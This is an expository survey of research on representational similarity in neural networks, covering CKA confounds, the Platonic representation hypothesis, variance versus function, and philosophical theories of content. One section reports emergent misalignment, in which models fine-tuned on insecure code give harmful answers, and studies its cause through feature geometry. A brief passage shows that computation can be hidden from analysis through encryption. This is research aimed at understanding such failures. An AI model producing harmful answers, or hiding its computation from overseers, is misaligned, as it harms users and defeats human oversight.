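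Width can inflate CKA scores. CKA compares two networks' tables of dot products between inputs' activations, including each input's dot product with itself, which can't be negative. Random vectors in a very wide space are nearly perpendicular, so both tables have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, and look similar whatever the networks have learned. If the activations in two networks of width d were independent noise, CKA on n inputs would be roughly d/(d + n). The ratio of width to inputs in the comparisons by Gröger and colleagues ranged from 0.19 to 8, which for pure noise would give scores from 0.16 to 0.89. Real activations vary mainly along fewer directions, so their baseline should be lower. Shuffling the order of the inputs in one network estimates this baseline without a formula. Width hardly affects nearest-neighbour overlap, whose chance level is k/(n − 1),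 or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

The other is depth. Researchers rarely know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they compare every pair of layers and report the best score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 chances of a high score, and two with 40 layers give 1,600. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle all the layers in the same way, find the best score again, and compare the real best score with the best scores from shuffled data. They showed with simulated networks that correcting each pair of layers separately before choosing the best is not enough.

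They applied these corrections to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images and captions. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ranking by ability fell from 0.86 before correction to 0.45 after. For Procrustes similarity, which measures how well one set of activations fits the other after the best possible rotation, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For nearest-neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that depends mostly on short distances showed no alignment after correction, so the models' activations seemed to match in which inputs were neighbours but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Results for video models were similar. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, named after Plato's student, that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

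The new hypothesis is closer to the original than its name suggests. Huh and colleagues had relied mainly on nearest-neighbour overlap, and the trend in that measure remained. The global trends became much weaker but did not disappear, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.45. The absence of a trend also wouldn't rule out global similarity, since two models can be fairly similar without larger ones being more so.

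### How local the shared neighbourhoods are

The ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 are the closest 1%, but they may not be very close. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a picture of a car. In a small collection, the vision model and the language model may both choose the same other car because there is nothing closer. In a larger one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car in any pose.

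The share of ten nearest neighbours that a vision model and a language model had in common fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million, which was still far above chance. Pairs of models with the same type of input kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the size of the collection alone doesn't explain the drop. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, the overlap between image and text models stayed steady as the collection grew. The shared neighbourhoods therefore seem to be broad categories. If so, the local agreement that Gröger and colleagues found and the global agreement that they doubted both reflect the same coarse similarity.

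The trend for more capable language models to align better with vision models also looks less certain with newer models. When Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with 55 language models, recent ones that did better on reasoning benchmarks did not align better. The trend partly continued on two of the original work's measures of language ability.

Koepke and colleagues tested whether captions reduce the similarity between image and text models by leaving out too much. They generated captions of up to 500 words for the images in ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes. Longer captions increased the similarity, but only up to about 100 to 250 words. Even then, the RSA score between image and text models was only 51 to 58% of the score between different vision models. For CKA, it was 83 to 92%, probably because CKA depends mostly on a few dominant directions, and these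 directions separate broad groups.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share coarse structure but arrange the details differently. But in their own results, within a single ImageNet class, where only details distinguish the images, RSA between image and text models reached 77 to 85% of the level for vision models. That gap is much smaller than the one for the whole collection, so the models must differ in more than how they arrange similar images.

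### Neighbours without distances

Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which inputs are close, whereas CKA is global and also depends on how close they are. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) separated these two differences by adding a global measure that does not compare distances. For each network, they find the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. They calculate what fraction of the links two networks have in common. In the four-input example, both trees link cat to dog, car to bus, and cat to car, so the score is 1, even though the lengths of the links differ.

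Using the same 204 pairs of models and the same kind of correction, You and colleagues found that overlap between the trees also increased with model size. They then required the networks to agree on distances too. Each shared link or neighbour counted as

exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / τ),

where D_A and D_B are the distances in the two networks after rescaling, and τ (unrelated to the threshold above) sets how much disagreement to tolerate. If one distance is 20% longer than the other, the pair counts as 0.83 when τ is 1, 0.16 when τ is 0.1, and almost nothing when τ is 0.01.

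| Tolerance τ | Neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter test can only lower the scores, so the drop is less informative than the fact that the advantage of larger models also shrank. As models grow, their representations become more similar in which inputs they group together, but there is much less evidence that the exact distances between inputs become more similar too.

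The claim that this agreement is global is less well supported. A minimum spanning tree links every input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links join nearest neighbours. This makes some of the 0.97 correlation between the tree scores and the neighbour scores inevitable. The study by You and colleagues also used the same 1,024 images and captions as the earlier work, so the objection about coarse categories applies to the trees too.

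### Why translations look alike in the middle layers

Language models represent a sentence and its translation most similarly in their middle layers. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues explain this in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (2026) by assuming that sentences have a hidden hierarchy, with abstract content at the top and words at the bottom. They created artificial languages in which a sentence starts as one symbol and every symbol expands into two at each of four levels, giving 16 tokens. The languages share the rules for the upper levels but have different rules and symbols at the lower levels. Sentences in two languages are translations of each other if they have the same upper levels.

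The known optimal method for predicting the next token in such a language works upwards from the tokens so far to estimate the hidden symbols, then downwards to the next token. If a network performs these steps in successive layers, its first and last layers will deal with symbols specific to one language, and its middle layers will also contain the shared ones. Similarity should therefore peak in the middle layers. It should never be perfect, because the network has to keep some language-specific information for its output, and it should be weaker for languages that share fewer levels. Small transformers trained on the artificial languages behaved this way, even when each language had its own network.

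Similar neighbourhoods don't guarantee that a network represents the two languages along the same directions. Doshi and colleagues trained a linear probe for a shared symbol on one language and applied it to the other within the same network. When the training data contained no mixed-language sentences, the probe transferred poorly however much data the network was trained on, even though the neighbourhoods had become similar. Mixing parts of one language into sentences of the other made the directions match, and doubling the rate of mixing roughly halved the training data needed for this. A high nearest-neighbour overlap is therefore no reason to expect a probe or a steering vector to work across languages.

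The theory also predicts that subtracting whatever is linearly predictable from the previous layer should make translations look more alike, because a middle layer carries old language-specific information along with newly computed content. This held across most layers of Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B for English sentences and their Polish and Romanian translations. The result is better evidence for the theory than the middle-layer peak, which researchers already knew about when they built it.

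Doshi and colleagues suggest that images and captions could also be two surface forms of one hierarchy, but their experiments cover only languages. The theory also assumes that the upper levels of the hierarchy are shared. It explains how networks could come to represent common structure in their data, but not how much structure images and text have in common.

### From similar tables to a shared account of the world

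Even if every distance were the same in two networks, that wouldn't show that they had the same model of reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations from different modalities align, but argues that the step from there to a Platonic reality is unmotivated. In the formal argument of Huh and colleagues, the underlying reality is a probability distribution over events. The paper objects that representations can't converge to a distribution, because a distribution is not a representation.

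The table of co-occurrence scores in the mathematical argument is a representation of the distribution, so a defender could say that networks converge to one. But the table contains much less than most people would expect from a model of reality. For instance, the score for smoke and fire is the same in either order, so it doesn't indicate which causes the other. Two networks can also share a mistake. If both learned from books that classify whales as fish, their tables could match perfectly and place whales among the fish.

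Matching similarity tables also don't establish what the networks' activations represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that methods based on covariance, such as those used to support the Platonic hypothesis, cannot determine whether a state that occurs in response to dogs represents dogs or a wider class that includes things easily mistaken for dogs. It suggests looking at how the network uses the representation in a task, since networks with similar tables may still compute different things from their representations.

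## Whether the network uses the geometry that an analyst measures

Researchers who find a clear pattern in a layer's activations often conclude that it matters to what the network does. The reasoning has three steps:

1. The pattern explains much of the variance in the activations, meaning that it accounts for much of how they differ from one input to another.
2. The more variance a pattern explains, the more it matters to the network's computation.
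3. So this pattern matters to the computation.

Analysts can measure how much each feature varies in a network's activations, but they often assume that the features that vary most matter most to the network. Principal component analysis relies on this assumption by keeping the directions with the most variance. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) relies on it too, because the features that vary most contribute most to the distances between activations. One way to test the assumption is to train a network on features that are equally important by design.

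### An easy feature and a hard one

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network with two outputs on lists of 32 binary inputs. One output had the easy task of reporting the value of a single input, and the other had the hard task of reporting whether the number of ones among four other inputs was odd. The two features were statistically independent, and the network learned to report both without error on new data.

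In the last layer before the outputs, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5% (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Representation biases*). The variance from the easy feature had kept growing long after the network mastered that feature, especially while the network was learning the hard one. A plot of the top two principal components showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and no visible trace of the hard feature.

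Suppose, for example, that a network's activation is (±3, ±1). The first sign encodes an easy feature and the second a hard one, and all four combinations are equally common. Both features can be read perfectly from the activation, but the easy one explains 90% of the variance. Two inputs that differ only in the easy feature are 6 apart, and two that differ only in the hard feature are 2 apart. If RSA compares these distances with those in a second network by rank correlation, the result is 0.87 when the second network represents only the easy feature and 0 when it represents only the hard one. If the two coordinates had equal magnitude, both correlations would be 0.5.

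The trained networks gave similar results. Those that had learned both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on several hard features looked less like each other than like networks trained on easy features of the same inputs. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this might explain some of the convergence between large models, which could agree mainly on simple features that any training objective would teach. They also consider a more optimistic explanation, that practical constraints push all learning systems towards similar solutions.

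### Why the easy feature dominates

Part of the gap comes from the order in which the network learns the features. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more variance.

The other cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, which produce different geometries. XOR, for example, is true when exactly one of X and Y is 1. One network could compute "X or Y" and "not both", then check whether both are true. Another could compute "X but not Y" and "Y but not X", then check whether either is true.

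| Input (X, Y) | Activation in the first network | Activation in the second network |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

The first network gives identical activations to the two inputs where XOR is true, and the second does so for the two inputs where XOR is false. Both networks compute XOR perfectly, but the rank correlation between their activation distances is −1.

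If a network uses a mixture of such methods, the variance from the hard feature's inputs spreads over many directions, and only part of it corresponds to the final answer. Lampinen and colleagues therefore measured the variance explained by every combination of the four inputs. The gap remained large when the network learned both features together, but it disappeared when the network had learned the hard feature first. The spread of variance and the order of learning together seem to explain most of the gap.

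Other properties affected the variance. Transformers represented features more strongly if they came earlier in the output. Features present in 10% of the training data explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, but some of that difference follows from frequency alone. A feature that adds the same vector whenever it is present contributes variance in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is how often it occurs, so the rarer feature would explain only 36% as much even if both features added vectors of the same length.

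The bias towards easy features can also reverse. One type of image network represented shape more strongly than colour, even though colour was easier to learn. An analyst therefore can't correct for the bias with a standard adjustment.

### What variance does measure

Both features in the original experiment affected the network's answers. Lampinen and colleagues calculated how the average activation changed when a feature was present, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. This let them reverse the answers about either feature without changing the answers about the other, except when they moved the activations extremely far along the hard feature's direction.

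Reversing the hard feature took a much smaller push. In the example with activations (±3, ±1), a shift of just over 1 reverses the hard feature, while the easy one needs a shift of just over 3. Variance therefore matters somewhat, because it affects how much disturbance a feature can withstand. But the second step of the argument does not hold in general, because a feature that explains little variance can matter as much as one that explains a lot.

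Some variation also has no effect on the network's behaviour. The network has only two outputs, so at most two directions in its last hidden layer can affect them, and variation in the remaining directions is irrelevant. Ignoring variance altogether wouldn't solve the problem, because a measure that gave every direction equal weight would mostly measure noise.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

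The hard feature in the experiment was at least linearly readable. Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, to show that a system's internal states can be much harder to read.

In a simplified version of one such scheme, the secret key is an odd number, say 101. To encrypt a bit, we add a small random even number and a random multiple of 101 to it. To decrypt the result, we divide by 101 and check whether the remainder is odd. For example, 714 (1 + 6 + 707) and 407 (1 + 2 + 404) both encrypt 1. Their product, 290,598, leaves a remainder of 21, which is odd, so it encrypts 1, which is 1 AND 1. Their sum, 1,121, leaves a remainder of 10, which is even, so it encrypts 0, which is 1 XOR 1. Someone without the key can therefore carry out logical operations on the encrypted bits, as long as the small added numbers don't grow too large.

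Distances between the encrypted numbers give no useful information about the bits. For example, 713 encrypts 0, but the next number, 714, encrypts 1.

This proves that a system can compute with information that no simple analysis of its states would reveal, but it doesn't make such encryption likely in trained networks. Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, which may hint at why learning systems end up with simpler formats. The architecture also limits how obscure a network's encoding can be. The last layer applies a single matrix to its input, so any information the network outputs has to be close to linearly readable by then. Earlier layers are less constrained, as the two XOR networks show.

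### When the task determines the similarities

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out exactly when similarity reflects function in two-layer networks with no nonlinearity. Such a network turns an input x into the hidden activation W₁x and then the output W₂W₁x. As with the recommender's vectors, we can multiply one set of weights by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse, which can change the distances between hidden activations but not the outputs. This leaves so much freedom that, for a task about a hierarchy of items, Braun and colleagues found a solution whose hidden activations formed the shape of an elephant.

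Additional conditions can remove this freedom. In the table, X holds the training inputs.

| What the solution minimises, besides training error | Do the training data determine the similarities? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| ‖W₂W₁‖², the size of the overall function | No |
| ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², the size of the hidden activations and output weights | Yes |
| ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², the size of all the weights | Yes |

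The second and third conditions are essentially the two penalties that Steck and colleagues compared for recommender systems. The third and fourth generally give different similarities, so two networks that compute the same function can have an imperfect RSA score even if one meets the third condition and the other meets the fourth.

Neither good performance on new data nor robustness to noise in the inputs favours the last two conditions, because both depend only on the product W₂W₁. Robustness to noise in the weights does favour the third. Suppose a network has one hidden unit and needs w₂w₁ = 4. If small random errors with variance σ² affect each weight, the expected squared error for an input of 1 is about σ²(w₁² + w₂²). That is 8σ² if both weights are 2, but 17σ² if they are 1 and 4. Balancing the weights minimises this error, which rules out arbitrary rescaling.

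Braun and colleagues also took a ReLU network trained to recognise handwritten digits and changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label. This shows that such a network can exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one. Before the change, the similarities between the network's activations had reflected the task, and common training methods favour small weights. But Braun and colleagues regard this tendency as a bias of those methods, so researchers can't assume without further evidence that similar representations mean similar functions.

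### Hard tasks and networks without redundancy

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) are more optimistic in *Contravariance Theory*. They start from the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so two networks that solve the same hard task should resemble each other.

The first theorem assumes that an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) converts one network's activations into the other's at two adjacent layers. A ReLU neuron creates a bend in the network's function where its input crosses zero, and an affine map can't remove that bend. Each neuron whose bend matters to the task must therefore have a counterpart in the other network. If the layer has d neurons and any network of that design needs at least m of them to solve the task, at least a fraction m/d of the neurons match. For example, if the task needs at least 600 neurons in a layer of 1,000, at least 60% of the layer's neurons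 match.

A second theorem extends the agreement from the last layer to earlier ones. It requires the networks to be minimal, which roughly means that no layer has redundant neurons, and it has a negligible set of exceptions.

RSA needs a further correction, because redundant neurons change distances without changing the function. In the network with activations (±3, ±1), we could replace the second neuron with nine copies and divide their outgoing weights by nine. The outputs would stay the same, but the hard feature would explain as much variance as the easy one. Yamins and Nayebi separate the similarity table into a core that the task determines and a remainder that comes from redundancy. The remainder can dominate an ordinary RSA comparison, but once it is removed, the core behaves as the theorems predict. Yamins and Nayebi prove similar results for linear CKA.

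The theory gives a reason to expect agreement between networks, but it doesn't show that a feature's share of the variance within one network reflects its importance. The expected agreement also depends on the task being hard. The two XOR networks are equally small and solve the same task, yet their similarities are opposite. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that nobody has established whether real networks are close enough to minimal, or whether training avoids the exceptions. For transformers, the theory predicts matching attention heads and matching MLP neurons, but only an affine correspondence between residual streams. Since an affine map can change distances and angles, two models' residual streams may differ in similarity geometry even if the theory is right.

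### Features of the data or features of the model

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that methods such as principal component analysis and SAEs, which decompose one layer's activations in isolation, tend to find features of the activations instead of the features the model computes with.

Suppose a network receives pairs of numbers that always fall on a complicated curve when plotted, but it doesn't use the relationship between them. The curve will still appear in the activations, because the activations are transformations of the inputs. An analyst who found the curve would learn about the data but not about how the network works.

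The activations can also contain by-products of a computation. Suppose a layer of ten ReLU neurons approximates x², and the next layer uses only one weighted sum of the ten values. Only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space then affects the output, and nothing in the activations identifies it. One reader pointed out that the gradient of the output with respect to the activations does identify it. This supports the post's argument, because the gradient depends on what the network does next.

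A third example is an SAE trained on activations for red and blue squares and circles. Even if later layers use colour and shape separately, the SAE will tend to learn four features, such as "red square", because then only one feature has to be active at a time instead of two. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and equally long, "red square" and "blue square" will have a cosine of 0.5 because they share a shape. The analyst might notice this regular arrangement, but it would look the same if later layers used the four combinations instead.

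Several readers thought the post's title went too far. One suggested intervening on a feature to check whether the model uses it. The authors agreed that this gives some evidence, but doubted that it could distinguish the model's own feature from another with a similar direction. Another argued that knowing a model represents red squares is useful even if the model handles colour and shape separately. The authors replied that the same argument would justify studying raw neurons, which also contain all the information. That seems too dismissive, because people can learn more from a labelled SAE feature than from a list of neuron values. But if the aim is to explain why the network treats two inputs alike, it matters which features the later layers use.

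The paper acknowledges that it has no conclusive argument. It recommends using information from several layers, from gradients or from the weights, though combining layers is not enough on its own. If a layer merely rotates the curve in the first example, the curve will appear both before and after that layer even though the network hasn't used it.

### When fine-tuning spreads to nearby features

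Researchers can look for unintended effects of similarity by fine-tuning a network, which means training it further on a smaller data set. Language models fine-tuned on code with security flaws sometimes begin to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) propose that strengthening the features for insecure code also strengthens harmful features that point in similar directions.

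If fine-tuning adds αd₁ to an activation, where d₁ is the direction for insecure code, the measured value of a feature with direction d₂ changes by α(d₁ · d₂). If d₁ and d₂ are unit vectors with a cosine of 0.2, the second feature's value changes by a fifth as much as the first's. This calculation assumes that a feature's direction is also its readout vector. The assumption fails in the earlier example of "cat" and "happy", where adding more of the cat direction leaves the happy readout unchanged even though the two directions overlap.

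Minegishi and colleagues used SAEs to find the 100 features most strongly associated with insecure code, and did the same for secure code and toxic text. They then measured how close the code features were to the toxic ones, using the highest cosines between the groups.

| Model | Similarity of secure-code and toxic features | Similarity of insecure-code and toxic features | Misaligned answers after training on insecure code |
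|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.047 | 0.209 | 97 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.044 | 0.173 | 63 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.051 | 0.139 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.303 | 35 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.076 | 0.168 | 81 |

Insecure code was closer to toxic text than secure code was in every model, and incorrect advice about health, careers and law gave the same pattern in Gemma-2 2B. The secure-code figures are close to what random directions would give, since the highest of 100 random cosines in a space this size would be around 0.05. However, any feature in both the insecure and toxic groups would have a cosine of 1 with itself, so shared features might account for some of the difference. Similarity also predicts the amount of misalignment poorly across model families. Llama has the highest similarity but fewer misaligned answers than three of the other models.

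In a more practical test, the researchers mixed secure and insecure code and removed the half of the examples whose features were closest to the toxic features. Misaligned answers from Gemma-2 2B fell from 87 to 57, compared with 84 after removing half at random. Using a language model to select the examples to remove gave 59, so the geometry was useful but hardly better than a method that didn't use it.

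Minegishi and colleagues describe their evidence as mainly correlational, because they did not test how changing the angle between two features affects fine-tuning. The results fit the idea that similar directions cause the spillover, but insecure code and toxic text might share some other property that affects both the angles and the model's behaviour. The steering experiments by Kozlowski and Boutyline are stronger evidence that overlapping directions have effects, though they don't explain what happens during fine-tuning.

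### Testing whether a network uses a pattern

Interventions can show that a network uses a pattern, but each kind can mislead.

Adding a feature direction shows that the direction can affect the output. But a large addition may produce activations that never occur naturally, as straight-line steering between weekdays did. It can also overwhelm other causes. Suppose a model refuses a request if either of two features is high. Raising one far enough will produce a refusal every time, and a researcher might conclude that this feature is the only cause. Lampinen and colleagues call this causal preemption.

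Removing a direction has the opposite weakness. If both features are high, removing one leaves the refusal in place, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the removed feature plays no role. Removal can also damage other features whose directions overlap with the removed one.

Replacing part of an activation with the matching part from another input keeps that part within its normal range, but the combination with the rest may still be unusual. The replacement also transfers anything else that varies in the same directions. An analyst can better judge whether the effect is specific by comparing it with the effects of random replacements of the same size and checking that unrelated answers stay the same.

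All these tests can miss a weakly represented feature, because researchers usually choose what to intervene on by using PCA, regression or clustering, which may overlook it. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend starting from a thorough description of the network's behaviour and checking whether the known features explain all of it. In their experiment, changing the easy feature never affected the answers about the hard one, so something else in the network had to produce those answers.

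A network can use a feature even if the distances between its values don't matter, so a claim about similarity needs a further test. For example, if the distances between weekdays matter, small random changes to the activation for Monday should produce answers suited to Tuesday more often than answers suited to Friday. If the errors don't follow the distances, the network may still use the days' activations, but the measured distances are a poor guide to how it treats them.

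## Whether position in a similarity space gives an activation its meaning

A network's behaviour may follow the distances between its activations for the weekdays, but that leaves open why one of those activations represents Monday and not something else. The philosopher Paul Churchland has argued since the 1980s that a state represents what it does because of its position in a similarity space. In *Neurosemantics* (2007), he calls this view state-space semantics and contrasts it with the view that thoughts consist of wordlike symbols. In his account, a concept is a point, region or trajectory in the activation space of a group of neurons.

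Churchland's own example was a space of faces, simplified to three dimensions. Each dimension stands for a property such as nose width, and faces that look alike lie close together. Bickle, Mandik and Landreth (2019) illustrate in *Supplement to The Philosophy of Neuroscience* how a concept can also fill a region, with its prototype at the centre. A robin would lie near the centre of the region for birds and a penguin near its edge, which would explain why robins seem more typical.

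### Fodor and Lepore's objections

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All At Sea in Semantic Space*, object that the account presupposes what it is supposed to explain. Their argument, which they first made in 1992, goes roughly as follows:

1. Things are similar only in some respect. In a semantic space the dimensions supply the respects, so a position has no content unless the dimensions already have some.
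2. The dimensions can't get their content from positions in the same space, because the content of those positions depends on the dimensions. Using a second space to interpret them only moves the problem there.
3. Two people's concepts can be compared only if both concepts have positions on the same dimensions.
4. People have different beliefs, so their spaces are unlikely to share all their dimensions.
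5. The account therefore doesn't explain how two people can have similar concepts.

The face example supports the first premise, because if we replace nose width with the person's weight, distances in the space no longer predict which faces look alike. Something also has to determine which dimensions are right. We could locate apples in a space of colours, since typical apples are red, or red in a space of fruits, since typical red is the colour of apples.

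Churchland could escape the second premise by saying that the redness dimension gets its content from its causal connection to red things. But Fodor and Lepore ask why the concept of a dog shouldn't then get its content from its causal connection to dogs, in which case positions would no longer be needed to explain content.

For the fourth premise, they imagine two people who agree about Nebraska, except that one also believes it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. Only the first person's space has a dimension for distance from Guadalajara. People can also weight the same dimension differently, for example if one thinks literacy matters more in philosophers than in engineers and another thinks the reverse.

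### Comparing points instead of dimensions

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, reject the third premise. They argue that two networks represent things in the same way if the distances among one network's activations match the distances among the other's, whatever the dimensions are. They measure the match by correlating the two sets of distances, which is in effect RSA.

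Laakso and Cottrell tested this on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network received the samples in one of four formats, which the researchers compare to the sense organs of different species. Among networks that received the same format, the correlations between hidden-layer distances were all above 0.87. Across three of the formats, they were above 0.8. The fourth format, which numbered the samples in an order sorted by colour, gave somewhat lower correlations with the others.

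In a second experiment, the networks had between 3 and 10 hidden units. The average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.93 when they received input in the same format. Between two different formats it was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attribute to shorter training. The measure therefore worked well across different numbers of dimensions, but agreement between formats was less robust. Some of the agreement also comes from the shared labels, because networks that group each category into a tight cluster will have similar distances between activations whatever they learn about individual shades.

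In 1998, Churchland called this work a decisive answer to the challenge. Fodor and Lepore replied that he had confused two kinds of space. A neural activation space has one dimension for each neuron. In a semantic space, each dimension is a property that the thinker attributes to things. Matching brain states across brains of different sizes doesn't guarantee that the matched states have the same meaning.

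Fodor and Lepore give a counterexample in which two people agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are. One of them also has a dimension for animacy, and believes that rocks are more animate than turtles. Although the two people agree on every dimension they share, Fodor and Lepore doubt that they have similar concepts of a rock.

This is a good objection to Churchland's suggestion that a shared subspace is enough, but comparing distances would detect the disagreement. Suppose one person rates objects by hardness and weight, placing a rock at (3, 3), a brick at (3, 2) and a turtle at (2, 1). The rock is 1 unit from the brick and 2.2 from the turtle. If the other person keeps these values but adds an animacy of 4 for rocks and turtles and 0 for bricks, the rock is 4.1 from the brick but still 2.2 from the turtle. The rock's nearest neighbour is now the turtle, so the correlation between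 the two sets of distances will fall.

Laakso and Cottrell therefore answer the objection that spaces with different dimensions can't be compared, but they don't say how high the correlation must be for two people to share a concept. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* argues that their simulations can't answer the objection about background beliefs. The simulations are indeed a poor model of the Nebraska case, since every network saw the same samples and learned the same categories. They also don't address the second premise, because a table of distances between points doesn't show what the points stand for.

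### Holism and changes of meaning

Relying on relations between points raises a problem familiar from holism, the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to all other words. If holism is right, a change to one word seems to change the meaning of every other. Critics object that meanings would then be too unstable for communication, because no two people know exactly the same words in exactly the same way, and so no two people would ever mean the same thing.

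The objection applies to language models if the positions of their word vectors determine what the words mean, because those positions depend on which words occur together in the training text. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, distinguish absolute instability, in which the points move, from differential instability, in which the distances between them change relative to each other. Rotating the whole space moves nearly every point but changes no distances, so only differential instability threatens communication.

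Grindrod and colleagues built two small language models from growing collections of text to see how much the models' similarity spaces changed. A word's stability was roughly proportional to how often and how consistently people used it. The researchers conclude that the remaining instability lets meanings develop over time without making communication impossible.

Holism is also easier to defend because, although moving one word changes every word's relations, the change is tiny for most words. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs. If "mouse" moves towards "keyboard" and no other word moves, at most 9,999 distances change, and every other word keeps all but one of its distances.

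This defence works only if similar meanings are good enough, and Fodor and Lepore deny that they are. If Nixon is in a coma on his deathbed, his condition is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is still false. Someone who wants a diamond may not want an imitation, however similar it is. The blog post *Anxiety about the internal* likewise argues, about brain data, that similarity between neural responses doesn't determine when a representation is true or false.

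Churchland's regions are a partial answer, because a state can lie either inside the region for "dead" or outside it, with no need for degrees. But the region's boundary reflects how the system sorts cases, and a theory of content also has to explain how the system can sort them wrongly. If it puts a comatose man in the region for "dead", the geometry doesn't show that this is a mistake.

Grindrod and colleagues mention, but set aside, the possibility that words have the distributions they do because of what they already mean. On this less ambitious reading of the geometry, a word's position in a language model would be evidence of its meaning but not the source of it.

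### When two labellings fit equally well

Even if two networks have exactly the same table of distances, that may not determine what their points represent. For example, seven points evenly spaced on a circle could represent the days of the week. If we keep Monday where it is but swap Tuesday with Sunday, Wednesday with Saturday and Thursday with Friday, every distance between named days stays the same. We could also rotate all the names by one or more places. Of the 5,040 ways to assign the seven names to the points, 14 fit the distances exactly.

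Laakso and Cottrell avoid this problem by assuming that each point is already labeled with the stimulus that produced it. This assumption is reasonable in an experiment. In a theory of content, though, it means that a causal connection determines the labels before any distances are compared.

A defender of state-space semantics could reply that real spaces contain more than seven points. Adding "weekend" near Saturday and Sunday rules out most of the 14 labellings, and a vocabulary of thousands of words probably has no exact symmetry. With enough points, only one assignment of words to things might fit.

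That reply is fairly strong if we know in advance which relations among things in the world the distances are supposed to match. If any relation will do, a correspondence is easy to find. For example, we could assign seven coins in a drawer to the seven points and call two coins "neighbours" whenever their points are neighbours. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, notes that this worry goes back at least to a 1928 paper by the mathematician M. H. A. Newman.

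Reflections are a problem even when every point has the right label. Baker and colleagues describe a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. The person's visual states carry as much information about where things are as anyone else's. The distances between these states could also be the same, since reflection preserves distance. Yet the person at first reaches left for an object on the right. We would naturally say that their visual system misrepresents where the object is, but this is apparent only from how the rest of the brain uses the visual state.

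The same could happen in a language model that adds days using positions on a ring. If someone mirrored the positions of the starting days around Monday but left the later weights unchanged, the model would compute two days after Tuesday from Sunday's old position and output Tuesday. Mirroring the later weights to match would restore the correct answer, Thursday. The right labelling therefore seems to depend on what produces the activation and how the network uses it, as well as on the shape of the ring.

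### Causes and functions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes the simplest alternative, in which a state means "dog" because dogs cause it. In 1981, Fred Dretske proposed that a state's content depends instead on what it carries information about. Either theory would identify one of the 14 labellings as correct, because the word "Monday" produces one activation and "Tuesday" another.

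Both versions face what Fodor called the disjunction problem. In an example from *The Concept of Representation in ML*, a horse in poor light causes the same state as a dog. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "dog or horse in poor light", so the system hasn't made a mistake. The light reflected by the dog and the image on the retina are also causes of the state, and causation alone doesn't determine that the state represents the dog rather than one of these.

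In a language model trained only on text, the nearest link in the causal chain to an activation is a word. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compared such a model to an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages of two people on desert islands. It could learn how they use the word "coconut" without ever encountering a coconut. Coconuts could be said to cause the model's activation indirectly, by causing people to write "coconut", but Williams thinks this position is hard to develop because people constantly write about things that are absent, imaginary or in the past. A causal theory would have to explain why the activation represents the thing rather than the word, which is closer and more reliably present.

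Teleosemantics, most closely associated with Ruth Millikan, adds a standard of correctness based on function. Frogs snap at small black things that fly past. The habit survived because those things were usually flies, so the internal state that triggers the snap has the function of helping the frog catch flies. When the frog snaps at something else small and black, it has made a mistake, even though that object caused the state in the usual way.

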